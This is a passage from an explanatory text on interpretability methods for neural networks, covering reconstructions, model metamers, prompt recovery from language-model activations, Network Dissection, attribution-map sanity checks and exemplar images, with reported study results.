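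Several reconstructions from the same representation are more informative than one. A picture of a spoonbill with straight legs might suggest that the layer retains the bird's pose, but a second picture with bent legs would show that it does not retain the pose exactly. Agreement between reconstructions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run uses the same penalty, which may bias them all in the same way.

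### Images that match for the network but not for people

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can recognise images that a network represents in nearly the same way as a photograph. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations at one stage of a network as a given photograph does.

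The researchers started with noise and adjusted it to reduce the difference between its activations and the photograph's, as in inversion. They kept a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better, on three separate measures, than those of randomly paired photographs match each other. In the networks they used, images that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

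Participants briefly saw a photograph or a metamer and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could recognise metamers from early stages. In all ten standard vision networks tested, accuracy then fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the latest stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Different optimisation procedures changed their appearance somewhat but did not make them much easier to recognise. The result was the same for networks trained without labels and for two networks that recognise spoken words. Changes to training or architecture made some metamers more recognisable, but never as recognisable as natural images.

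The method has no strong penalty on unnatural images, so it can find patterns that no camera would record. Mahendran and Vedaldi restrict their search to natural-looking images because people use networks on photographs. Without such a restriction, the result is limited as evidence about photographs, which the same network may classify very well. This matters less for the purpose of the experiment, which was to test whether networks discard the same differences as human vision. If they did, people should recognise every metamer, however it was found.

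Feather and colleagues also found that metamers people struggled to recognise tended to be hard for other networks too. A network that has to recognise dogs must treat many different dogs alike, but this finding suggests that it also treats some images alike for reasons unrelated to the task. A single clean reconstruction from a late layer would not show these images, because it is only one member of a set that may be mostly noise.

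### Newer vision models

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses decoders to compare two vision foundation models, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Vision foundation models are large networks trained on a broad collection of images so that other programs can reuse their representations. These two have the same architecture, but SigLIP was trained only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. At the smallest of the four image sizes tested, each representation has 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image has colour values. Any loss at that size therefore comes from how the model uses the numbers, not from having too few of them.

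The researchers trained their decoders on 115,000 photographs and scored the reconstructions by their CLIP or SigLIP2 similarity to the originals. SigLIP2's representations gave better reconstructions at every size. A reasonable explanation is that SigLIP2 was trained on tasks that need more of the image's content, but the two models also learned from different subsets of the same collection, one in English and the other multilingual. These similarity scores also depend more on whether the scene is recognisable than on whether its details are exact.

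A second experiment tested how the representation stores colour. The researchers swapped red and blue in many images and compared the representations before and after. They looked for one fixed matrix $Q$ that would turn the 768 numbers at each position into their values after the swap. They required $Q$ to preserve lengths and angles, and to undo itself when applied twice, as the colour swap does. When they applied such a matrix to a representation and decoded the result, the colours in the image changed as predicted. This shows that a single linear operation can edit colour in the same way everywhere in the image, which is a stronger result than showing that colour is recoverable. It does not show that any later computation uses colour.

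Other attempts to invert foundation models produced very different images. *Readout Representation* (2025) optimised images through an untrained network whose structure favours natural-looking results. With CLIP, this method was unstable and often produced a single colour, even for early layers. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that inversions of ordinary CLIP and DINO models contained only noise of the kind found in adversarial examples. Models trained to resist such examples gave reconstructions that were generally closer to the originals, as measured by other models.

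Neither failure shows that the information is missing from the representation. A uniformly coloured reconstruction from an early layer is more likely to result from a failed search than from the layer having discarded the whole picture.

At the other extreme, *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) describes two image generators that reconstruct an image from its representation in DINOv2, a foundation model trained without labels. They reached peak signal-to-noise ratios of 16.86 and 14.33 decibels, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 14% and 19% of the full brightness range. The paper describes the local information as very good. With errors this large, a generator could still replace many lost details with plausible ones, so realistic images are poor evidence of what DINOv2 retains.

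### Recovering prompts from language models

For language models, there is a mathematical argument that nothing is lost. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost always holds for standard language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final layer's activations at the last token of a prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. If the weights start at random and go through any finite number $T$ of ordinary training steps, then with probability one

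$$s\neq s'\;\Rightarrow\;r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one setting that separates the two prompts. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and the researchers show that training steps don't move them into one. There are only finitely many prompts, so the argument covers all pairs at once.

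The small image network is different because its pixels can vary continuously during an inversion, and because replacing negative totals with zero is not smooth in the required sense. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem.

They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time by running the model on candidate tokens and keeping the one whose activations match. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in about 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last position alone is enough in principle, but the researchers have no efficient algorithm for that case.

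The success rate depends heavily on the search. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer, with ten-token prompts. A quick version recovered 35% of the prompts exactly, their standard version 66.9% and the most thorough 97.5%. The model and type of input were the same throughout, so the lower rates were due to weaker searches rather than a loss of information.

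*Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a network trained to reconstruct a language model's prompt from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The network often produces text similar to the prompt and sometimes recovers it exactly. As with AlexNet's class scores, the full set of probabilities contains much more information about the input than the top prediction alone.

### Is recoverable information in a useful form?

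Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This follows from their theorem, at least for exact activations. They also write that the last token's activations "faithfully encode the full input", which they consider a sound basis for probing and causal analysis. The quoted claim is true if "encode" means only that the activations determine the input, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model has organised the information for some purpose.

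The theorem also applies before training, so retention can't show what a model has learned. A language model with random weights has learned nothing about grammar or facts, yet any two different prompts still produce different activations.

Suppose a prompt contains a long number. The activations determine the number, so they also determine whether it is prime, even if the model cannot test for primes. A researcher could recover the prompt with SIPIT and then test the number on a computer, but the search and the arithmetic would happen outside the model. The model's later layers cannot rerun the model on thousands of candidate tokens to recover what an earlier layer received.

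The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the representations of two prompts. In the experiment, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.62 in the last layer. An exact search can detect a difference that has little effect on the model's output. Probes are needed to show that information can be read out linearly, and interventions to show that the model uses it.

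AlexNet's last layer retains information that the network doesn't use to choose its answer. The answer is the class with the highest score, but most of the information that lets a decoder reconstruct the photograph is in the low scores. Small changes to those scores could alter the reconstruction without changing the answer.

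## What do highlighted regions show?

Highlighted regions point to specific parts of the original photograph, unlike a reconstruction, which gives evidence about a whole layer. An activation map shows only where a unit is active, while an attribution map estimates which parts of the photograph an activation or a prediction depends on.

Suppose the small network processes a photograph of a dog on a lawn. A researcher makes an activation map for channel 12 by enlarging the channel's 8 by 8 grid to 64 by 64 pixels and laying it over the photograph as colour. The map contains only numbers that the network computed, apart from the enlargement. An attribution map for the "dog" score needs a rule for dividing the score among the pixels, and different rules give different maps.

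The prototype heatmaps in the table by Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas are most like activation maps. A prototype network compares the activations at each position of a late layer with learned lists of activations, called prototypes. In the small network, this would give an 8 by 8 grid of similarities for each prototype, which a researcher would enlarge in the same way. The network computes its class scores from these similarities, so the prediction does depend on what the heatmap shows. However, two regions with similar activations may not look similar to a person.

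### Matching a channel to a label

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used activation maps to label channels automatically. Its dataset, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

The method runs the network on every image and records a channel's activation at every position. It then sets a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. For each image, it enlarges the activation map to the size of the outlines and marks the pixels above the threshold. Finally, it compares the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L$ that belong to a concept:

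$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

This score, the intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Both counts cover all the images that have a label of the same category, so a few good matches alone can't produce a high score.

Suppose channel 12 has 400 active pixels, the label "fur" covers 300 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both. The union has 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 pixels, so the score is 60/640, or about 0.09. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, so channel 12 would count as a fur detector unless another label scored higher. It would count even though 340 of its 400 active pixels are not on fur and it is inactive on 240 of the 300 fur pixels. With the same totals, 27 shared pixels would be enough to exceed the threshold.

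Published examples match their labels better than this. On the project page, Bau and colleagues show sample detectors for houses, dogs, trains, plants and aeroplanes, with scores from 0.087 to 0.293.

The threshold also limits the score. Each channel marks only about 0.5% of the pixels in the dataset, so if a colour covers 10% of them, a channel active only on that colour can score at most about 0.5/10, or 0.05. A low score can therefore mean that the concept is common rather than that the match is poor.

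To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that most activated each channel of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The percentages below cover only the channels that people had already agreed on how to interpret.

| Convolutional layer | Channels people could interpret | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
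|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, participants accepted the automatic label for about 138 of the 256 channels. The method did worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures matched good human interpretations for only a minority of channels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that colours account for 36 of the 57 interpretable channels in the first layer, and objects for 114 of the 194 in the fifth.

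### Rotating the channels

If random directions in a layer matched concepts as well as single channels do, labels for single channels would mean little. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer. They applied a random rotation, which replaced each channel with a weighted combination of all 256. A rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original activations.

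After the rotation, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, and the count fell for both. When they retrained the network's last three layers, its accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones.

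The result supports studying channel 12 itself instead of a random mixture of channels. After the rotation, far fewer concepts on the list had a match above 0.04, even though the layer retained just as much information and a linear probe could read just as much from it. The number of detectors is therefore a separate property from those two. The rotated directions may still have been meaningful. For some of them, the images that activated them most looked consistent, such as all showing heads, but the overlap across the whole dataset was lower than for the best single channel.

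### Combining channels and combining labels

Network Dissection pairs one channel with one label. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, kept the label but allowed several channels to contribute. They marked each channel's active positions as before, then learned a weight $w_k$ for each channel so that the weighted sum predicted the concept's outline:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

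Here $A_k$ is the activation map of channel $k$ and $T_k$ is its threshold. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the channel exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If every channel but one has a weight of zero, this reduces to the single-channel method.

On images held back from training, combinations of channels outlined concepts better on average than the best single channel, and scored up to four times as high for some colours. In AlexNet's fifth layer, accuracy at outlining concepts peaked with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Fong and Vedaldi also found that one channel often helps to encode several concepts.

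This is compatible with the rotation experiment. Single channels match concepts better than random combinations do, but combinations chosen using labels match them better still. Because Net2Vec uses labels to choose its combinations, it shows, like a linear probe, that a concept can be read from the layer with a weighted sum. This is a weaker claim about any one channel than saying that the channel responds more strongly to that concept than to others.

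*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes the opposite extension, which keeps the single channel and combines labels with AND, OR and NOT. A formula such as "(cat OR car) AND white" has its own set of pixels, so the overlap score can be computed as before. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search, which keeps the best formulas found so far and, as *CoSy* (2024) explains, extends each with another concept.

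The formulas corrected some misleading labels. For example, one channel that seemed to detect bullrings turned out to detect fields in general. The researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen channels, using formulas of ten concepts each, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and the other 31% were polysemantic. A higher score for longer formulas is weaker evidence, because the best formula of up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best single label. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) also points out that beam search, which was used to find the formulas, isn't guaranteed to find the one with the greatest overlap.

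All three methods depend on a list of concepts. If channel 12 responds to spoons the colour of dog fur and the list has no such concept, the channel will get a poor score or a label that covers only part of its behaviour. Longer formulas help only if the list contains the concepts they combine. More recent methods replace human outlines with a segmentation model that can outline whatever a researcher names. However, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports that memory still limits the number of concepts, because the model produces a separate map for each. The paper's results also remain sensitive to gaps in the list.

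### Dividing a score among pixels

An attribution map starts from a single number, such as the "dog" score $S$. The simplest method displays the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, the same kind of gradient that activation maximisation uses to alter an image.

The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from importance. Suppose the score equals the amount of fur up to 1 and then stops rising, and a photograph has a fur value of 2. The gradient is zero, although removing all the fur would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a later method, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the photograph. Let $d_i$ be the total change in pixel $i$ along the path, and $g_i(t)$ the gradient for that pixel at a fraction $t$ of the way. The pixel's value on the map is then:

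$$d_i\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

On the path from 0 to 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole score.

Grad-CAM works with the activation maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It gives each channel $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel's activations, and adds up the weighted maps:

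$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$Z$ is the number of positions, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. In the small network, the class score is a weighted sum of channel averages, so $\alpha_k$ is the channel's weight for "dog" divided by 64. Before ReLU is applied, the 64 numbers in the map add up exactly to the "dog" score, apart from any constant term. For this network, Grad-CAM therefore shows exactly how much each position in the third layer contributes to the score, but not how much each pixel contributes.

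RISE uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the photograph, records the network's score, and repeats this thousands of times with different masks. A pixel's value is the average score over the runs in which that pixel was visible. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) describes this family of methods as treating the network as a black box. RISE directly measures how hiding parts of the photograph affects the score, but the network may respond unusually to partly hidden photographs because they are unlike those it was trained on.

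### Does the map depend on the network?

A simple edge detector can outline a dog in an image without using a neural network, so an attribution map that outlines the dog can look convincing without showing anything about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A method that is useful for finding faults in a network should give a very different map once the network has lost everything it learned. The main example was Inception v3, which classifies photographs.

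| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Large change |
| Grad-CAM | Large change |
| Integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input | Positive and negative values become scrambled, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

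The second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, even though the network had learned nothing general about zeros. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could also mistake such a network's integrated-gradients map for a legitimate map.

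Two mechanisms explain much of this. Integrated gradients and similar methods multiply the gradient by the input, so a bright digit on a black background remains visible whatever the gradient is. The structure of a convolutional network also makes edges stand out. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter and found that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's nearby positions are active. In a uniform area, these positions are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. It changes at an edge, even if the filter's weights are random.

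A method can pass the tests without being accurate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that passing is a necessary condition, which even the most naive method should satisfy. For example, a method that produced random dots from the network's weights would easily pass the first test.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the first test depend on the images, so failing it may also reveal less than it first seemed to. The researchers built images that each contained a shape and a digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network. Both it and the ordinary gradient passed these modified tests, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either method. In an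 ordinary photograph, the object that matters is often also the one with the strongest edges, which would make the maps of trained and random networks look alike. The safest conclusion from the original failure is that guided backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs shouldn't be read as evidence about a network's weights, although the method may reflect the weights in other settings.

Researchers have since used the tests on other kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer version to a transformer designed to be interpretable. Randomizing the transformer's weights greatly changed its maps.

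### Different maps from equivalent classifiers

A map can depend on the weights and still vary in ways unrelated to the predictions. Gairola and colleagues froze pretrained networks, trained only a linear classifier on their representations, and compared two losses for training it. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the others. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

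To score the maps, they combined photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the correct photograph. With layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the layers in shares, the change of loss raised this percentage considerably:

| Frozen network | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
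| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

This is because cross-entropy depends only on differences between class scores. Suppose a researcher adds 3 to the weight from channel 12 to every class in the small network. For any given photograph, all ten scores rise by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. But the Grad-CAM map for "dog" now gives channel 12 much more weight, and so does the map for "aeroplane", which may highlight fur as a result. Cross-entropy is the same for both sets of weights, whereas binary cross-entropy penalises high scores for the wrong classes. Gairola and colleagues used this method to build two classifiers with identical predictions, whose maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

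For standard networks, Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the input did not improve consistently. For vision transformers, three other attribution methods improved by 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, while the classifiers' accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points.

Highlighting anything inside the correct photograph counts towards a map's score in this test, so a map that highlights the dog and one that highlights the lawn beneath it can score equally well. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that a map is more faithful in every respect. Gairola and colleagues also used a test based on boxes around the objects, in which a map would lose points for highlighting the lawn even if the classifier relied on it.

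Mapping the difference between two scores, such as "dog" minus "cat", can avoid this problem. The added weights cancel out in the difference, so equivalent classifiers give the same map if the method treats the classifier's weights linearly. However, this map explains only why the network scored "dog" higher than "cat".

### The highlighted position and the pixels behind it

When a researcher enlarges an 8 by 8 grid to 64 by 64 pixels, each activation covers a square of 8 by 8 pixels. But each activation in the small network's third layer depends on a square of 29 by 29 pixels, about 13 times the area. If the bright square lies on a dog's cheek, the pixels that caused the activation could belong to the eye or the ear.

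The pixels that most affect the activation are more likely to be near the middle of the patch. With 5 by 5 filters that move two pixels at a time in all three layers, the central pixel can affect the activation through 49 sequences of grid positions, but a corner pixel through only one. This makes the centre more influential on average, although the learned weights can favour a pixel further out. The same caution applies to Grad-CAM, even in the small network, where it describes the third layer exactly.

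Vision transformers don't have even this limit. They divide an image into patches and represent each as a list of numbers, called a token. A mechanism called attention can then update each token with information from any of the others, so a token in a deep layer can depend on any part of the image.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) interprets about 6,600 of the directions found by sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of three vision transformers. Directions in early layers mostly responded to patterns within a single patch. One detected L-shaped corners when they were well aligned with the patch grid, but not when they were split across several patches. Other directions responded to position, such as a particular row or column. These position detectors became more diffuse in deeper layers, probably because attention mixed information between tokens.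 The paper also reports that many tokens encode similar features, so a wide highlighted area may be one piece of information repeated across many positions.

The location of a highlighted region is sometimes misleading. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described unusually large activations in tokens from plain background areas. These tokens held more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens did, and less about their own patches. An activation map could therefore highlight an empty patch of sky even though nothing in the sky matters. A researcher has to change pixels and measure the activation again to find out which ones matter.

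### Which property of the region matters?

Even a perfectly accurate location doesn't show which feature the unit responds to. If the map for channel 12 highlights a dog's flank, the channel could be responding to the fur's texture, its brown colour, the curve of the body or the presence of a dog, since all of these are in the same place. Broden's labels are ambiguous in the same way, because a single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

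People and Network Dissection sometimes labelled the same regions by different properties. Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet channel "crosswalk", while people wrote "horizontal lines". It labelled another with the texture "chequered", where people saw windows. The overlap score can rank such labels, but it can hardly separate two properties that nearly always occur together in the dataset.

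Retraining experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the less obvious property is often important. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise objects and continued training it on places. The labels of 117 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer changed. The researchers found that 47 of these channels had kept a similar shape between the old and new concepts, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour, while only 13 had kept a similar type of object. One channel that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Its original label was reasonable for the photographs available, but the channel may have been responding to whiteness as much as to dogs.

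A researcher can separate the effects of the properties by changing one at a time, for instance by turning the dog's fur green or smoothing its texture, and running the network again. The comparison should use the activations rather than the heatmaps, because heatmaps are often rescaled so that the brightest point always has the same colour. A rescaled map could look identical even if the activation had fallen by half.

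## What do exemplar images show?

A highlighted region shows where a unit is active in one photograph, but several properties of that region could cause the activity. Exemplars are the real photographs that activate a unit most, and comparing them shows what they share. If the exemplars for channel 12 include brown, white and black dogs, the channel probably doesn't depend on brown.

### From a dataset to nine photographs

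To find exemplars for channel 12, a researcher runs the small network on a dataset $D$ of, say, 50,000 photographs and records the channel's average activation $a(x)$ for each one. The researcher then sorts the photographs by this number and displays the top nine. The first of them is

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in D}a(x)$$

Unlike activation maximisation, this search needs no gradient and no penalty on unnatural images.

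Exemplar images depend on how the photographs are ranked and whether they are cropped. Ranking by the channel's average activation across positions favours photographs that fur fills from edge to edge, while ranking by its highest single activation favours photographs with one strongly activating patch, such as a small dog in the distance. Whole photographs don't show which part excited the channel, so a viewer may think it responded to the dog when it responded to the lawn. A crop of 29 by 29 pixels around the strongest position contains everything that could have affected that activation, but it removes the surrounding scene, so a patch of brown hair could belong to a dog, a bear or a rug.

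A researcher can also show the photographs with the lowest activations, for contrast. This helps less in the small network because its filters replace every negative total with zero. Hundreds of photographs might have an average activation of zero, and any nine of them would count as the lowest.

Without activation values, exemplar images don't show how strongly the channel responds. Nine images will always rank highest, even if the channel barely responds to anything in the dataset.

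### Why use real photographs?

If the researcher chooses the dataset well, exemplars can come from the kind of data that the network processes in use. They are photographs, so a smoothness penalty can't have removed fur or a generator added eyes. For the same reason, the similarity check that visualisations failed is no objection to exemplars.

Eyes, faces and fur usually appear together, so channel 12's top nine images might fit all three interpretations. To separate them, a researcher who suspects fur can check where sheepskin rugs and hairless dogs fall in the full ranking of 50,000 activations. If the rugs rank near the top and the hairless dogs near the middle, fur is the better interpretation. This works only if the dataset contains such photographs and the researcher thinks to look for them.

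### Below the top of the ranking

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect the top photographs account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each photograph in the ImageNet validation set. The average of the two changes, each taken as a share of the network's total, is the channel's impact $I$ on that photograph. With the $n$ photographs sorted from the highest activation to the lowest, the share of impact that belongs to the top fraction $\beta$ is

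$$TI(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i\le\beta n}|I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i\le n}|I(x_{(i)})|}$$

| Photographs included | Average share of the impact | Share if all photographs mattered equally |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 10% |
| Top half | 77.5% | 50% |

The top 15 photographs matter about nine times as much as average ones, but they are so few that they account for almost none of the total impact. Part of the remaining impact may have little to do with what the photographs show. Later layers can come to rely on a channel's usual level as a kind of constant, and setting the channel to zero removes that constant for every photograph. Setting it to its average instead would better estimate how much the channel's variation matters.

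The content of the images can also change further down the ranking. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range into eight equal bands and plotted which classes appeared in each. One channel responded to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down, so its exemplars alone would not have shown the response to dog-like animals. Another responded to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different levels.

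*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes a method for labelling units automatically, reports a similar check. Its labels fitted the top 0.1% of photographs well, but photographs sampled from the top 1% and the top 5% showed quite different things. This is partly because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class, or 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector of one class would have unrelated photographs from 51st place onwards. A perfect detector's activation should drop sharply after the 50th photograph, whereas a slow decline suggests that the unit also responds to other content.

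One remedy is to show photographs from several parts of the activation range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) applies the same idea to logical formulas, computing a separate one for each band of activations. The result is harder to read. Oikarinen and Weng count 15 concepts per unit in these formulas, and cite work by Zimmermann and colleagues in which units quickly became harder for people to understand as the range widened.

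### One neuron, three interpretations

Exemplars also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron and collected the sentences that activated it most.

Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from online novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked consistent, so a researcher who saw only one could have said what the neuron responds to with some confidence.

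To find out how common this was, the researchers used four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. They showed sets of ten sentences to annotators, two per set, and asked whether each set had a pattern, such as a shared topic, phrase or length. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
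|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron's ranking | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random sample | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the collections, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average. The sample is small and covers the last layer of one model, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the collections occupy regions of BERT's representation so different that a linear classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, whether or not the direction encodes that topic. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, and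 another recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions.

Unusual sentences made the illusion worse but didn't fully explain it. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

Some associations between neurons and words did hold in all four collections. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, as activation rose in all four collections. Chance would produce a steady change in one collection about 1.7% of the time, and agreement across all four far less often. But these were words like "can" and "she", which a reader looking for a theme in ten sentences would hardly notice.

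The equivalent test for channel 12 is to repeat the ranking on a different set of photographs. If the new set shows furnished rooms, the top nine might show carpets. If the carpets activate the channel as strongly as dogs do, it becomes more likely that the channel responds to fur or a similar texture. If they activate it much less, they may just be the most dog-like things in the set.

### Random directions have exemplars too

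In BERT, people found patterns for random directions as often as for single neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already reported this for images. They used a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, and searched photographs or digits that the network had not trained on for

$$\arg\max_{x\in D}\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the representation in one layer and $v$ is either a single unit or a random direction. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of the activations. For digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded stroke near the bottom, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents. They judged the images by eye without counting anything, so they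 could have missed a moderate difference.

Random directions probably yield coherent sets because a photograph's score is a weighted sum of channel activations. A photograph reaches the top only if several heavily weighted channels are strongly active at once, and photographs that activate the same channels tend to look alike. A coherent set therefore shows that the layer places similar photographs close together, but not that this direction has a special role in the network.

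In Network Dissection, random rotations removed most of the matches between channels and labelled concepts. This is compatible with Szegedy and colleagues' finding, because the nine photographs that score highest along a random direction can be similar even if the direction matches no labelled concept across the whole dataset.

As a control, a researcher can mix channel 12's exemplars with those of random directions and ask people to judge how consistent each set is. If they don't judge the channel's set to be more consistent than the others, its consistency is weak evidence about the channel.

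### Photographs the unit ignores

Exemplars show what a unit responds to, but not the similar items it ignores. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a unit whose top texts are all harmful requests. A researcher might use it to study how a language model handles harmful requests in general, even though the unit responds to only some of them.

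Researchers have measured the sensitivity of units in sparse autoencoders trained on language models. For each unit, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, ten from the top of the activation ranking and five from lower down. A language model then wrote ten similar texts. The unit's sensitivity is the fraction of these new texts that activate it. The procedure uses no written description of the unit, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

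In an autoencoder with about a million units, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the units tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability. Most of these responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

A low score could also mean that the new texts were poor imitations. The researchers therefore had annotators compare texts that had failed to activate a unit with texts that did activate it, without telling them which were which. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the unit's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

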